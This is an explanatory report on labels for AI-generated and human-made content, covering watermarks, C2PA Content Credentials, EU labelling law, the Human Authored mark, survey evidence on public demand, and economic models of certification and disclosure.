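# Labels for AI-generated and human-made content: who wants them, how they work and how they compare with organic and fair-trade certification

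## What AI labels and human-made marks are

Labels for AI-generated and human-made content indicate to people, or their software, whether AI was used in making a text, picture, recording or video. An AI label is a visible or audible notice that someone made or altered the content with AI, and it is often required by law. A human-made mark, which may be worded "AI-free" or "no AI", is a voluntary sign that people made a work. A machine-readable mark is a signal, in a file or attached to it, that software can read but people cannot.

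### One photograph and one book

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in December 2026 and sells it to a news site. If her camera supports Content Credentials, it writes a provenance record into the file, which describes where the picture came from and how it has changed. Content Credentials are an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching such a record under a cryptographic signature. The signature lets software that supports the standard detect later changes to the picture or the record.

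Suppose an editor at the site then uses a generative tool to add a stranded car that was never there. If the tool supports the standard, the record gains an entry that attributes the change to AI. The company behind the tool may also have embedded a watermark in the picture, which is a machine-readable mark inside the content itself. In text, a watermark can be a statistical pattern in the choice of words. IPTC (2026), the body behind the news trade's photo-metadata standard, notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for AI companies to apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It adds that only C2PA's technology fits the code's description of the metadata.

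A reader of the news site sees none of this, so the site has to add an AI label. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers an optional icon in three variants. According to Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, the accompanying words are "AI + GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI and "AI + MODIFIED" for content partly altered by AI.

If nobody had used AI on the picture, the photographer might have wanted a human-made mark instead. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* reported in March 2026 that many photographers simply write on their social media profiles that they use no AI.

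The most conspicuous label on a novel is likely to be a human-made mark. Authors can register books published in the United States with the Authors Guild, the American writers' association, and print its Human Authored logo on the cover and the copyright page. Some publishers have their own stamps, such as the "Human Written" stamp that Faber and Faber puts on some titles.

Less visibly, the novel has an entry in ONIX, the data format publishers use to describe their books to shops. Since August 2023, publishers have been able to name AI as a contributor in that entry. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 62 released* (2023) gives an example from EDItEUR, which maintains the format, in which a book written by one person and illustrated by another is listed as "assisted by" artificial intelligence because the illustrator worked from AI-generated images. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released*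 describes later codes that let a publisher link to a certificate or declaration that the book contains no AI-generated content.

The same book can have both kinds of entry. The Human Authored mark covers only the text, not the pictures, so the author in EDItEUR's example could in principle claim it while the trade record lists AI among the contributors, and both would be accurate.

AI labels are rarer on novels, even those written by a chatbot. The EU's duty to label text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Even that text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control of its substance and a person or organisation bears editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility, for publishing it. A missing AI label therefore does not show that a person wrote the text. If a chatbot wrote it, the text might still carry a watermark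 in its choice of words, which copying or printing does not change.

| Sign | Who attaches it | Who reads it | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | The publisher of the content, or the platform that shows it | Anyone who looks or listens | Someone made or altered this with AI |
| Watermark | The AI system, while it generates the content | Software that knows the pattern | This came from a particular AI system |
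| Content Credentials | The camera, editing program or AI tool that handled the file | Software that supports the standard, which may then show a badge | These tools did these things to the file, and the record is intact |
| Human-made mark | The author or publisher | Buyers | People made this, apart from whatever AI use the scheme tolerates |
| ONIX code | The publisher | Shops' software | AI contributed, or a certificate or declaration exists that it did not |

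### Who does what

EU law calls the company that supplies an AI system its provider, and the organisation or person that uses the system professionally its deployer. For the flood picture, the maker of the editing tool is the provider and the news site is the deployer. The editor who added the car is not a deployer, because she acted under the site's authority. If the freelance photographer had added the car herself for a paid job, she would have been a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who fakes a flood picture to amuse his friends is neither, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

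The provider must add the machine-readable mark, and the deployer must add the AI label. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's watermark alone, because people must be able to perceive the label without any special tool.

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made a piece of content, either by reading a mark or by analyzing style. A known watermark is stronger evidence than style because an AI company put it there on purpose. Estimates based on style rely on how AI tends to write or draw, and people can write that way too. Failing to find a watermark doesn't establish much, since the content may come from a system that adds none, or someone may have removed the watermark.

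Human-made labels differ in who backs the claim. Anyone can print "no AI" on a cover. A certification mark offers more assurance because it is a trademark that others may use only if their goods meet a stated standard, and its owner can sue anyone who uses it without a licence. Human Authored is a registered certification mark, and according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors who use it sign an agreement promising that people wrote the text. The Guild verifies the authors' identities but does not vet the manuscripts. This is self-certification, in which the seller declares that the standard is met and is liable if the declaration is false.

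The alternative is a third-party audit, a check by someone other than the seller or the buyer. Books by People, a company that vets authors and looks into whether they use AI, is closer to that.

The book trade's ONIX code for "third-party certification" is meant for both Human Authored and Books by People, although Human Authored's certifier never examines how the author wrote the book. Someone judging a mark therefore needs to know what the certifier examined, not just that there was one.

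Nearly every scheme also needs a threshold for AI use. De minimis use is AI use too small to count against a human-made claim, and the usual example is a spelling checker. The Guild lets a tool correct errors but not add text or change it appreciably.

### Origin, truth and consent

All the signs described so far are claims about origin, meaning how something was made. They don't cover whether the content is true or whether the AI involved was trained with permission.

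C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is accurate. The software checks that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. A genuine photo of last year's flood can have a valid record and still appear under a caption that dates it to yesterday. A chart that AI drew from correct rainfall figures would qualify for an "AI + GENERATED" icon and would still be accurate. An author can also make up an entire memoir without using AI.

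People do confuse the origin of content with its truth. The law firm RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) summarises a House of Commons Library paper according to which generic "AI-generated" labels tend to make readers believe content less, even when it is true. The Library paper separates "process-based" labels, which explain how the content was made, from "impact-based" labels, which warn that it could mislead or do harm.

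The EU's rule on deepfakes combines the two, because the label states the content's origin but the duty to attach it depends on the risk of deception. EU law defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI generated or manipulated, that resembles real people, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. A film studio that generates a background with AI will usually not have to label it as a deepfake, because audiences do not expect a film's background to be real.

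The consent claim is about the AI system and the works its makers trained it on. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that launched in January 2024, certifies this claim, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Nonprofit Launches to Certify Copyright Friendly AI Practices* (2024). Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, a company qualifies if all its training data is licensed for the purpose, openly licensed on suitable terms, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the company. The company must also vet its data suppliers and keep records of what it trained on, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year.

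A picture from a certified generator is as AI-made as one from any other generator. The certificate requires consent, but a licence from a record label or stock-image library counts, so a company can be certified even if no one asked the individual musician or photographer.

Content Credentials can include a similar-looking statement about whether a creator allows AI training on the work. That statement records the creator's wish about future use of one photograph, not the data used to train the model that altered it.

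### Why nobody can check the claim by reading

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can see a tomato's colour before paying and learn its taste by eating it, but she can't tell from the tomato whether the farmer used organic methods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called this last type a credence quality in their 1973 paper, *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A credence good is a product whose key quality buyers cannot check even after using it.

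Organic food is the standard example because "organic" describes how a farmer worked. A laboratory may find traces of a forbidden pesticide, but a clean result does not prove that the farmer followed the rules on soil, feed or fertiliser. Shoppers still pay a premium, or extra price, for the labelled product, although they have only somebody's word for how it was farmed.

Finishing a book likewise doesn't help a reader know whether a person or an AI wrote it, because both can produce the same paragraph. When the Authors Guild launched its mark, it complained that AI-generated books "sometimes even read like human-authored books", according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). The Guild says in its FAQ that it knows of no truly reliable way to test a work for AI-generated material.

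People also mistake human-made work for AI. The photographer Robert Wilson told PetaPixel that sceptics online had dismissed one of his real shoots as AI. Anyone could examine the pictures on screen, but that did not help him.

Because buyers can learn so little about a product's origin from the product itself, they have to trust whoever stands behind the mark. A false claim is easy to make and can earn the same premium as a true one, so without some check, dishonest sellers do as well as honest ones. Software can detect AI origin where a reliable watermark is present, but human writing doesn't leave an equivalent pattern in a text.

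### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- August 2023: ONIX gains a code for AI as a contributor to a book.
- September 2023: TikTok introduces a label for AI-generated videos.
- January 2024: Fairly Trained launches.
- March 2024: YouTube starts to require disclosure of realistic AI-made video.
- May 2024: Meta starts to put "Made with AI" labels on Facebook and Instagram posts.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
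- January 2025: the Authors Guild releases its first Human Authored logo.
- 1 September 2025: China's labelling rules take effect.
- March 2026: the BBC counts at least eight rival human-made marks; the Authors Guild issues a new logo.
- 10 June 2026: the European Commission publishes the final code of practice.
- 20 July 2026: the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) clears guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties.
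- 24 July 2026: the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, appears in the Official Journal.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties begin to apply.
- 2 December 2026: the transition period ends for AI systems that were on the market before August, and their providers must now mark what the systems generate.

### The decisions, in order

1. Whom the label is for. A novelist who wants to stand out and a voter who wants to know whether a video is real need different things from it.
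2. Whether to mark what AI made or what people made.
3. What the law already settles. The news site with the added car has no choice about its label, while the novelist has complete freedom over hers.
4. Which machine-readable marks to attach, and what to conclude when one is missing.
5. What "human-made" permits and who checks it. Outlining with a chatbot, AI illustrations and synthetic audiobook narration all need a ruling before the first dispute.
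6. How to pay for the checking and what to do about cheats, which organic and fair-trade certifiers have had to work out already.
7. How to get shops, platforms and competing schemes to accept the mark, given that buyers already face at least eight.
8. How to tell whether the label works, which means deciding beforehand whether success is a better-informed reader, a higher price or fewer people deceived.

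## Who wants content labelled, and why

In some surveys, most people say they want content labelled. Companies with something to sell paid for many of these surveys, and writers sometimes cite them on questions the pollster never asked. To judge whether the demand is real, it helps to check the exact question, who answered it and whether they gave anything up by answering as they did. When an organisation asks for labels, it helps to check what it wants them to leave out.

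### Distrust of AI

Americans are wary of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys for the website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive answers in every one. He used only surveys of randomly chosen people, because opt-in polls, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample asked the same question.

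| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% see more harm than good | 9% see more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 42% expect a negative effect on the country | 17% expect a positive one |
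| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose it, which helps explain why far fewer people look positive in its survey than in Quinnipiac's. In Pew's yearly results, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

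None of the five questions mentions labels, and people distrust AI for many reasons. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect it to reduce the number of jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, but someone worried about losing a job may not care whether a novel was written by AI. Only 27% in the same Gallup and Bentley survey trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so buyers may doubt a company's own claim that it used no AI. There is also support for regulation in general, with 65% of adults saying the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

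### Where the 76% comes from

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It asked how important it was "for you to be able to tell" whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text. 46% answered "extremely important" and 30% "very important". The question did not mention labels, but people often quote the combined figure in favour of AI labels, saying that 76% of Americans want them. Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, an article for online marketers, reported it that way.

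Wanting to be able to tell whether AI made something is close to wanting a label, but some people may have detection software in mind, or want to get better at spotting AI content themselves. People also tend to give high ratings when asked how important something is. In the same survey, 73% said it was extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is, but probably fewer plan to read about it.

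Pew also asked how confident people were that they could tell AI-generated from human-made content, and only 12% were extremely or very confident. A few weeks later Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reported that 57% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat confident. Most of the gap exists because Verasight's figure includes people who were "somewhat confident". Adding the 35% of Pew's respondents who gave that answer brings its figure to 47%. The remaining ten points could come from the samples or from the answer options, since Verasight's respondents could say they were not sure.

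Some surveys ask about labels directly, and support is about as high. A survey by RWS, a translation and content company, found that over 80% of 5,000 consumers in 14 markets wanted them (Turner, *Consumers Call for Clear Labelling of AI-Generated Content*). Meltwater, which sells media monitoring, and the pollster YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 people in seven markets, and 86% of the Australians among them thought brands should label AI-generated material (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians demand AI labelling as trust concerns grow*). People clearly like the idea of labels, but it's much less clear that they would act on them.

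### What readers and listeners would do with a label

In October 2025 Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 1,539 US consumers, and half said they would prefer to give their business to brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other customer-facing content. Poll answers like these are weak evidence of what people will buy, because respondents do not have to spend any money. In a shop, the AI-free brand may cost more, and shoppers may not know which brand it is. Sales records and experiments with real choices are better evidence.

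Support falls when survey questions move from disclosure to action. The streaming service Deezer commissioned a survey from Ipsos in 2025. Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure*, citing Reuters, reports that 73% supported disclosure when a service recommends AI tracks, 45% wanted a way to filter them, and 40% said they would skip AI songs entirely, which is a stated intention rather than observed behaviour.

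According to Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used*, 97% of the Deezer respondents had also just failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one when they gave their views. That probably raised the share who wanted disclosure. The test may also exaggerate how hard listeners find it to recognise AI music. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so a pass rate of 3% suggests that these songs were unusually misleading. When Luminate itself asked US gamers, only 3% said that games need no disclosure of AI use, but the other three options were all some form of disclosure. The share who chose the most detailed form, 49%, is more informative.

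Pew Research Center came closer to measuring the value of a label when it asked half of its 2025 sample to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they really liked. 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their view wouldn't change. Combined with the 76%, this means that at least about a quarter of adults think it important to be able to tell AI pictures from human ones but would like the painting just as much either way. For a song, 58% said their view wouldn't change.

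People mind AI use more when they rely on the content for information. In the same survey, 56% said they would be less confident in what they had learned from a news article if AI had written it, and 71% would think less of a candidate who had used AI to write a speech. The Meltwater and YouGov survey shows the same pattern. According to the Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*, 21% found AI acceptable in news reporting and 18% in political advertising, compared with 53% in entertainment.

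This is a problem for anyone selling a human-made mark on novels or songs, where people mind AI least. But a voluntary mark doesn't need most buyers to want it. If even a fraction of the 38% who told Pew they would like the song less meant it, they would be a very large market.

Readers and listeners tend to ask for broad labelling. They lose little from it, though they may disbelieve something true because it is labelled. Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), research for the UK government, describes seven events where more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 discussed life online. Their most consistent practical demand was mandatory labelling, with a visible marker on anything AI had created or edited. The young people kept raising AI themselves, without the researchers pushing the subject.

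### What 11,520 responses can show

The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. That is more than twice Pew's sample, but the responses are a much worse guide to public opinion. According to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most came from right holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had circulated.

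The consultation was mainly about whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. Labels came up near the end, in questions 40 to 42. Of those who answered these questions, the "vast majority" wanted labels on wholly AI-made output. The government gave no percentage for this, although it did report that over 90% wanted AI developers to disclose their training sources.

Savanta's research shows how much self-selection can shift a survey result. In its representative sample of more than 5,000 parents, 76% agreed that social media should have a minimum age of 16. Among more than 39,000 parents who chose to answer a public consultation, more than 90% supported a ban. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, but Savanta warns that the parents who volunteered were more likely to hold strong views, a bias that a larger sample does not correct.

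A self-selected sample can still show which groups have a stake, what rule each wants and where they disagree. It is most useful when a respondent accepts a rule that would bind its own products. Adobe, which sells AI image tools, told the government that wholly AI-generated content "warrants automatic labelling", which is stronger evidence than the same statement from many illustrators. But Adobe also has an interest in labelling, because it helped to found C2PA and gains if Content Credentials become normal.

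Respondents disagreed, however, about work that people make with AI's help. A few wanted a label on anything with a generative element. Others, including most of the trades below, wanted narrower labelling.

### Authors, musicians and photographers

Labels could help creators show buyers that their work differs from a cheaper substitute. But creators could lose out if labels also cover their own use of AI, which is common. An Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries found that 86% used generative AI, according to *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). Adobe has an interest in a high figure, but even if the true rate were half that, labels could affect many creators.

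Authors have done the most to set up their own labels. When the Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark, it said that readers have a right to know whether AI wrote a text and that writers need to be able to stand out in "AI-saturated markets". The mark allows AI for research and brainstorming, and at first only Guild members could use it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, the British music industry body UK Music asks for a legal duty to label wholly AI-generated music, because it says listeners have a right to an informed choice. It also asks for copyright enforcement against AI companies, mandatory records of what they trained on, and a licensing market.

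Photographers worry most that their work will be mislabelled. The Association of Photographers told the UK consultation that labels should apply only to machine-generated output, not to photographs that people have edited with AI tools. It warned that some software and contract terms don't allow for this distinction, so a real photograph cleaned up with an AI tool could be presented to customers as AI-generated.

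The Creators' Rights Alliance went further than these groups. It wanted labels on all work, so that audiences and right holders could tell human work from AI-generated work, and it wanted AI developers to add metadata and watermarks automatically when the work is created.

### Publishers and film companies

News publishers have good reason to avoid an AI label, since 71% of respondents to the Meltwater and YouGov survey found AI use in news unacceptable. The EU exempts editorially reviewed text, which makes the label fairly easy to avoid, but the exemption does not cover pictures. Book publishers have more to gain from human-made labels, and Faber and Faber uses its stamp in the hope that some readers will care.

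Film and television producers asked for the narrowest rule of any creative trade. Pact, which represents them in Britain, told the consultation that labels should be required only "where there is a tangible risk of harm", such as deepfakes. It said producers already use AI-assisted tools to edit background colours or alter how actors look, and that labelling this content as AI-generated would not be practical. Pact's objection is reasonable for backgrounds, which the EU's deepfake rule also mostly exempts. But viewers might well want to know that software altered an actor's face, and Pact's rule would not require anyone to tell them. Advertising a film as AI-free would be even harder than labelling these edits, because the distributor would need every production company and effects house to account for its tools.

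### Platforms, AI companies and advertisers

Platforms are dealing with a large volume of AI uploads. By the time of its survey, Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 AI tracks a day, about a third of all uploads, up from 18% that April. Labels let a platform keep the uploads while offering listeners some choice, but the platform has to check the content and may anger people whose work it labels wrongly. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, went further and banned AI music in January 2026, and the games shop Steam has clarified its rules on what counts as AI, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. TikTok, Meta and Google run their own labelling schemes, though Meta and Google have also warned against labelling too much.

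AI companies gain from labels that make their products acceptable to regulators and the public, but they lose customers who would rather not disclose that they used AI. Adobe proposed to the UK consultation that wholly AI-made content be labelled automatically, and that users be given a tool to label edited work if they chose. This suits a company that sells editing software. Adobe argued that automatic labels on edits would confuse people and devalue creators' work. OpenAI said that it had developed solutions for images, audio and video but had found none that worked for text, because anyone can have another model reword it. This is a real obstacle, but exempting text would also leave ChatGPT's main output unlabelled.

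Surveys give advertisers mixed evidence about labelling. In the RWS survey, 62% said that transparency would increase their trust in a brand. In the Meltwater and YouGov survey, 32% said they would trust a brand less if they knew that its content came from AI, and the overall effect on trust was negative. Both results can be right, because RWS asked about openness in general and the other survey asked about learning that content came from AI. Advertisers who use AI therefore have reason to praise transparency but delay labelling, while those who use none have reason to say so in their adverts. Gartner advised marketers to make AI "transparent, optional and clearly beneficial".

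### Governments

Governments mostly want labels to guard against deception. Britain said in March 2026 that it would consider mandatory labels to protect consumers from disinformation and deepfakes, according to Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026). China's rules focus heavily on security and misinformation. Labels also appeal to ministers because the public likes them and companies pay for them, although somebody has to enforce them and AI firms may object.

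China, the EU, South Korea and California all have labelling laws. Britain has none, and its progress since the consultation has been slow. The UK government's report proposed exploring good practice with industry and watching other countries. In May 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed to setting up a labelling taskforce, with an interim report in the autumn (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The industry association techUK expects the taskforce to showcase best practice (*A reset not a retreat on AI copyright*), and UK Music complains that this falls short of a legal requirement.

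The UK Parliament motion *AI content labelling* (2026), tabled in June and signed by 31 MPs, calls for mandatory labels. It cites a KPMG study in which 72% of the UK public were unsure whether they could trust online content because of AI. This is another figure that measures distrust rather than demand for labels.

The young people at Savanta's events explicitly asked for labels, but Illingworth (2026) searched the government's response to the wider consultation on children online and found no mention of them (*The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*). On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask what progress the government had made in establishing the taskforce and whether the autumn report was still coming (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

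### Protecting buyers or protecting incomes

Producers may want labels for two reasons. One is that buyers deserve to know what they are paying for. The other is that labels may keep some customers from switching to cheaper AI-generated work. A session musician, for example, can't match the price of a track that software makes in a minute. The Authors Guild openly gives both reasons, so we can't tell from mission statements which one matters more.

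Protecting buyers and protecting producers' incomes are both reasons to label wholly AI-made work, since when an AI novel fools a reader, a novelist has often lost a sale too. The two motives lead to different requests when producers use AI in their own work. Concern for buyers would be a reason to label that work as well, but a producer who cared only about income would want labels only on competitors' work.

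Most of the detail in the requests reflects how each group earns its money. UK Music wants the duty to cover only wholly AI-made music, so a human band that used AI on half a track would be exempt. The photographers' exemption covers the editing they do, and Pact's covers film-making. The Guild allows its mark on work with a plot suggested by a chatbot, as long as a person wrote the sentences. People with nothing to sell made different requests. The teenagers wanted a marker on anything AI had edited, and the largest group of gamers wanted details of which characters, dialogue and art came from AI.

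Producers also rarely ask for labels alone. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* reports that the House of Lords communications committee combined "robust labelling requirements" with a case for licensing. In the UK consultation, 88% of online responses supported requiring licences in all cases. Asking for licensing as well is sensible if the aim is income, because labels don't provide any payment, and most Americans say they would like a song just as much after learning that AI made it.

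A label that covers both retouched and invented portraits doesn't tell buyers much, which is a reasonable defence of the narrow line. But that supports adding a second, milder label, like the EU's "AI + MODIFIED" icon, and the groups that wanted a distinction mostly asked instead for flexible or optional rules on assisted work. The Creators' Rights Alliance is the main exception. Its request for automatic marking fits the buyer-protection explanation better, although automatic marking would also help right holders find and challenge AI copies.

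A label that serves producers' interests can still be accurate, but self-interested producers will probably push to set the permitted amount of AI just above what they already use. Whoever sets up a human-made mark should therefore ask buyers separately what they think its words mean.

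## Whether to mark the AI-made or the human-made

If either every AI-made book or every human-made book had a label, readers could tell the two apart. The choice of which to label matters because no scheme reaches every book, and because sellers of human work have a reason to label it, while sellers of AI work have a reason not to.

### Used cars and unlabelled books

The standard economic argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is mostly about used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a good one or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so some don't sell. That lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

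In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so any sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price p, owners offer only cars worth p or less to them. The average car on offer is worth p/2 to an owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

The same thing could happen with books. Suppose readers value a human-made novel at $10 and an AI-made one at $4, and a human author needs $7 a copy to keep writing. Readers who can't tell the two apart will pay the average value, which is 4 + 6h dollars if h is the share of unlabelled books written by people. If h falls below one half, the price drops below $7, human authors leave, and only AI novels remain, at $4. Each lost human novel was worth $3 more to a reader than its author needed for it.

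Real authors don't all need the same price, so they would leave gradually. When h is 0.6, the price is $7.60, and an author who needs $8 has already stopped. Her departure lowers h a little, which brings the price closer to the least the next author will accept.

The best data on h come from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon. The detector found no AI text in 62.9% of them, a light amount (up to a quarter of the text) in 17.1%, and more than that in 20%. If readers treated a book with any AI text as AI-made, the price in the example would be $7.77. If they treated books with a light amount as human-made, it would be $8.80. Detectors make mistakes, and these shares cover the whole period from January 2023 to March 2026. Books with no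 detected AI text fell from nearly all sales in early 2023 to roughly 60% by the second quarter of 2026.

Human authors are also earning less. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 and 2025 and found that revenue per book fell in seven of eight genre groups, even for books with no detected AI text. This fits Akerlof's account but doesn't prove it, because the number of books with sales in a quarter grew about 19-fold over the period while revenue grew about ninefold. That would cut the average author's earnings even if every reader knew which books were AI-made. Labels can reduce confusion about which books are AI-made, but they can't do much about competition from the growing number of books.

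Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand name works because disappointed customers stop buying. It helps less when readers never learn that a work they thought was human-made was made by AI, which is why so much of the argument about human-made work is about certification.

### What a mark is worth, and to whom

With a reliable human-made mark that costs $1 a copy, a marked novel sells for $10 and the author keeps $9. That is $2 more than she needs, so she can stay in business even if every other book on the site is AI-made.

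But if more than five-sixths of unlabelled books are human-made, the unlabelled price is above $9 and she earns more without the mark. So even a good scheme may struggle to recruit authors if it launches while AI books are still rare.

Cheats are a bigger threat. If a fraction f of marked books is AI-made, and readers know this, the marked price falls to 10 − 6f dollars. The honest author keeps 9 − 6f, which is less than $7 once f exceeds one third. A free mark would last until half of the marked books were AI-made. Readers would then know no more about a marked book than about any book in an unlabelled market where half the books were AI-made.

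An AI novel that sells for $4 without the mark could sell for up to $10 with it, so sellers have a reason to claim it falsely. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) write in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that a mark stays informative only if the premium is larger than the cost of honest proof and smaller than the cost of a false claim, including the risk of punishment. Here the premium is $6, and a false claim costs the same $1 as an honest one before any penalty, so the expected penalty has to be more than $5 a copy. If the scheme catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be more than $50 for every copy sold.

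McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium to rise as AI content spreads while human work gets easier to imitate, so checks that are good enough now may not be later. They also suggest that the condition is partly met automatically, because an AI-made product can't carry a human-made mark without making the claim false. But a false claim still earns the premium until somebody exposes it.

### When silence gives the answer

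Sellers who can prove what they are selling may disclose it without a law requiring them to. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer does best to assume that anything he withholds would put her off, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best to tell her everything. Grossman made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*.

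Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose a shop stocks equal numbers of novels written by people (worth $10), novels that people drafted and AI rewrote ($7), and novels written by AI ($4). Without labels, each sells for the average value, $7. Writers who didn't use AI label their novels and get $10. The remaining books are worth $5.50 on average, so writers whose books AI rewrote disclose this and get $7. Only the AI novels are left without a label, so readers can infer that AI wrote them.

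A human-made mark would be all anyone needed if novelists, like the salesman in Milgrom's model, could prove their claims and could not lie. Readers would then assume that unmarked books were AI-made, a process called unravelling. The car owner in Akerlof's model can't prove anything. A novelist is somewhere between the two, and unravelling can stall in several ways.

- **Proof is costly.** According to *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), people who commission digital art pay partly for the artist's effort, and artists can struggle to show what they contributed. Drawing in front of the client would be good proof, but it takes time for every client who has doubts.
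- **Honest sellers may have no proof.** An author who kept no drafts looks the same as one who is hiding something, so readers can't safely assume the worst about everyone who stays quiet.
- **Buyers don't think about what is missing.** *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, the pictures people like tend to be the ones they credit to a person, whoever or whatever made them. Someone who assumes that a good book must be human isn't suspicious of silence.
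- **Sellers don't know what buyers want.** CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses sellers who are unsure of their audience's preferences and so choose to say nothing. An illustrator who used AI for backgrounds may have some clients who object and others who like the lower price.
- **Lies are cheap.** Milgrom's result depends on buyers trusting whatever the seller does report. If anyone can print "no AI" on a cover, the words stop separating one book from another.

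Unravelling is often incomplete in other markets too. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports that makers of healthier food tend to use voluntary nutrition labels while makers of unhealthy food often don't, and that mandatory labels then shift demand by showing buyers the unfavourable information. Demand would not shift if all buyers had already inferred from a missing label that the food was unhealthy.

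Unravelling doesn't seem to have started among the Amazon novels. None of the 14,419 came with a statement that it did or didn't contain AI text. Many came out before any well-known mark existed, and human authors had little to gain from saying they hadn't used AI while AI books were scarce.

Economists show a similar reluctance in their papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models an author deciding whether to acknowledge that she used AI. If she stays silent, she bears a personal burden b. If she discloses, the paper's n authors share a stigma s, because readers don't know who used the tool. Readers already suspect a paper without a disclosure with probability r, so disclosing adds only the remaining stigma. She discloses when b is greater than (s/n)(1 − r). The model therefore predicts that bigger teams disclose more often, but in the raw data authors working alone did so most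 often. Only 1,167 of 16,300 papers, about 7%, had a recorded disclosure, and nobody knows how many of the others used AI.

### Who labels without being forced to

In the book example, a human author gains 6(1 − h) a copy from a believable mark, before paying for the mark, while an AI seller who discloses loses 6h a copy.

| Human share of unlabelled books | Unlabelled price | Human author's gain from a mark, before its cost | AI seller's loss from disclosing |
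|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.40 | $0.60 | $5.40 |
| 70% | $8.20 | $1.80 | $4.20 |
| 50% | $7.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

Sellers of AI books benefit most from hiding AI use when such books are rare, because buyers will then tend to assume a book is human-made. Once AI books are common, human authors have the most to gain from marking their work as human-made. AI labels therefore tend to need a law or a platform rule, while sellers can start human-made marks themselves.

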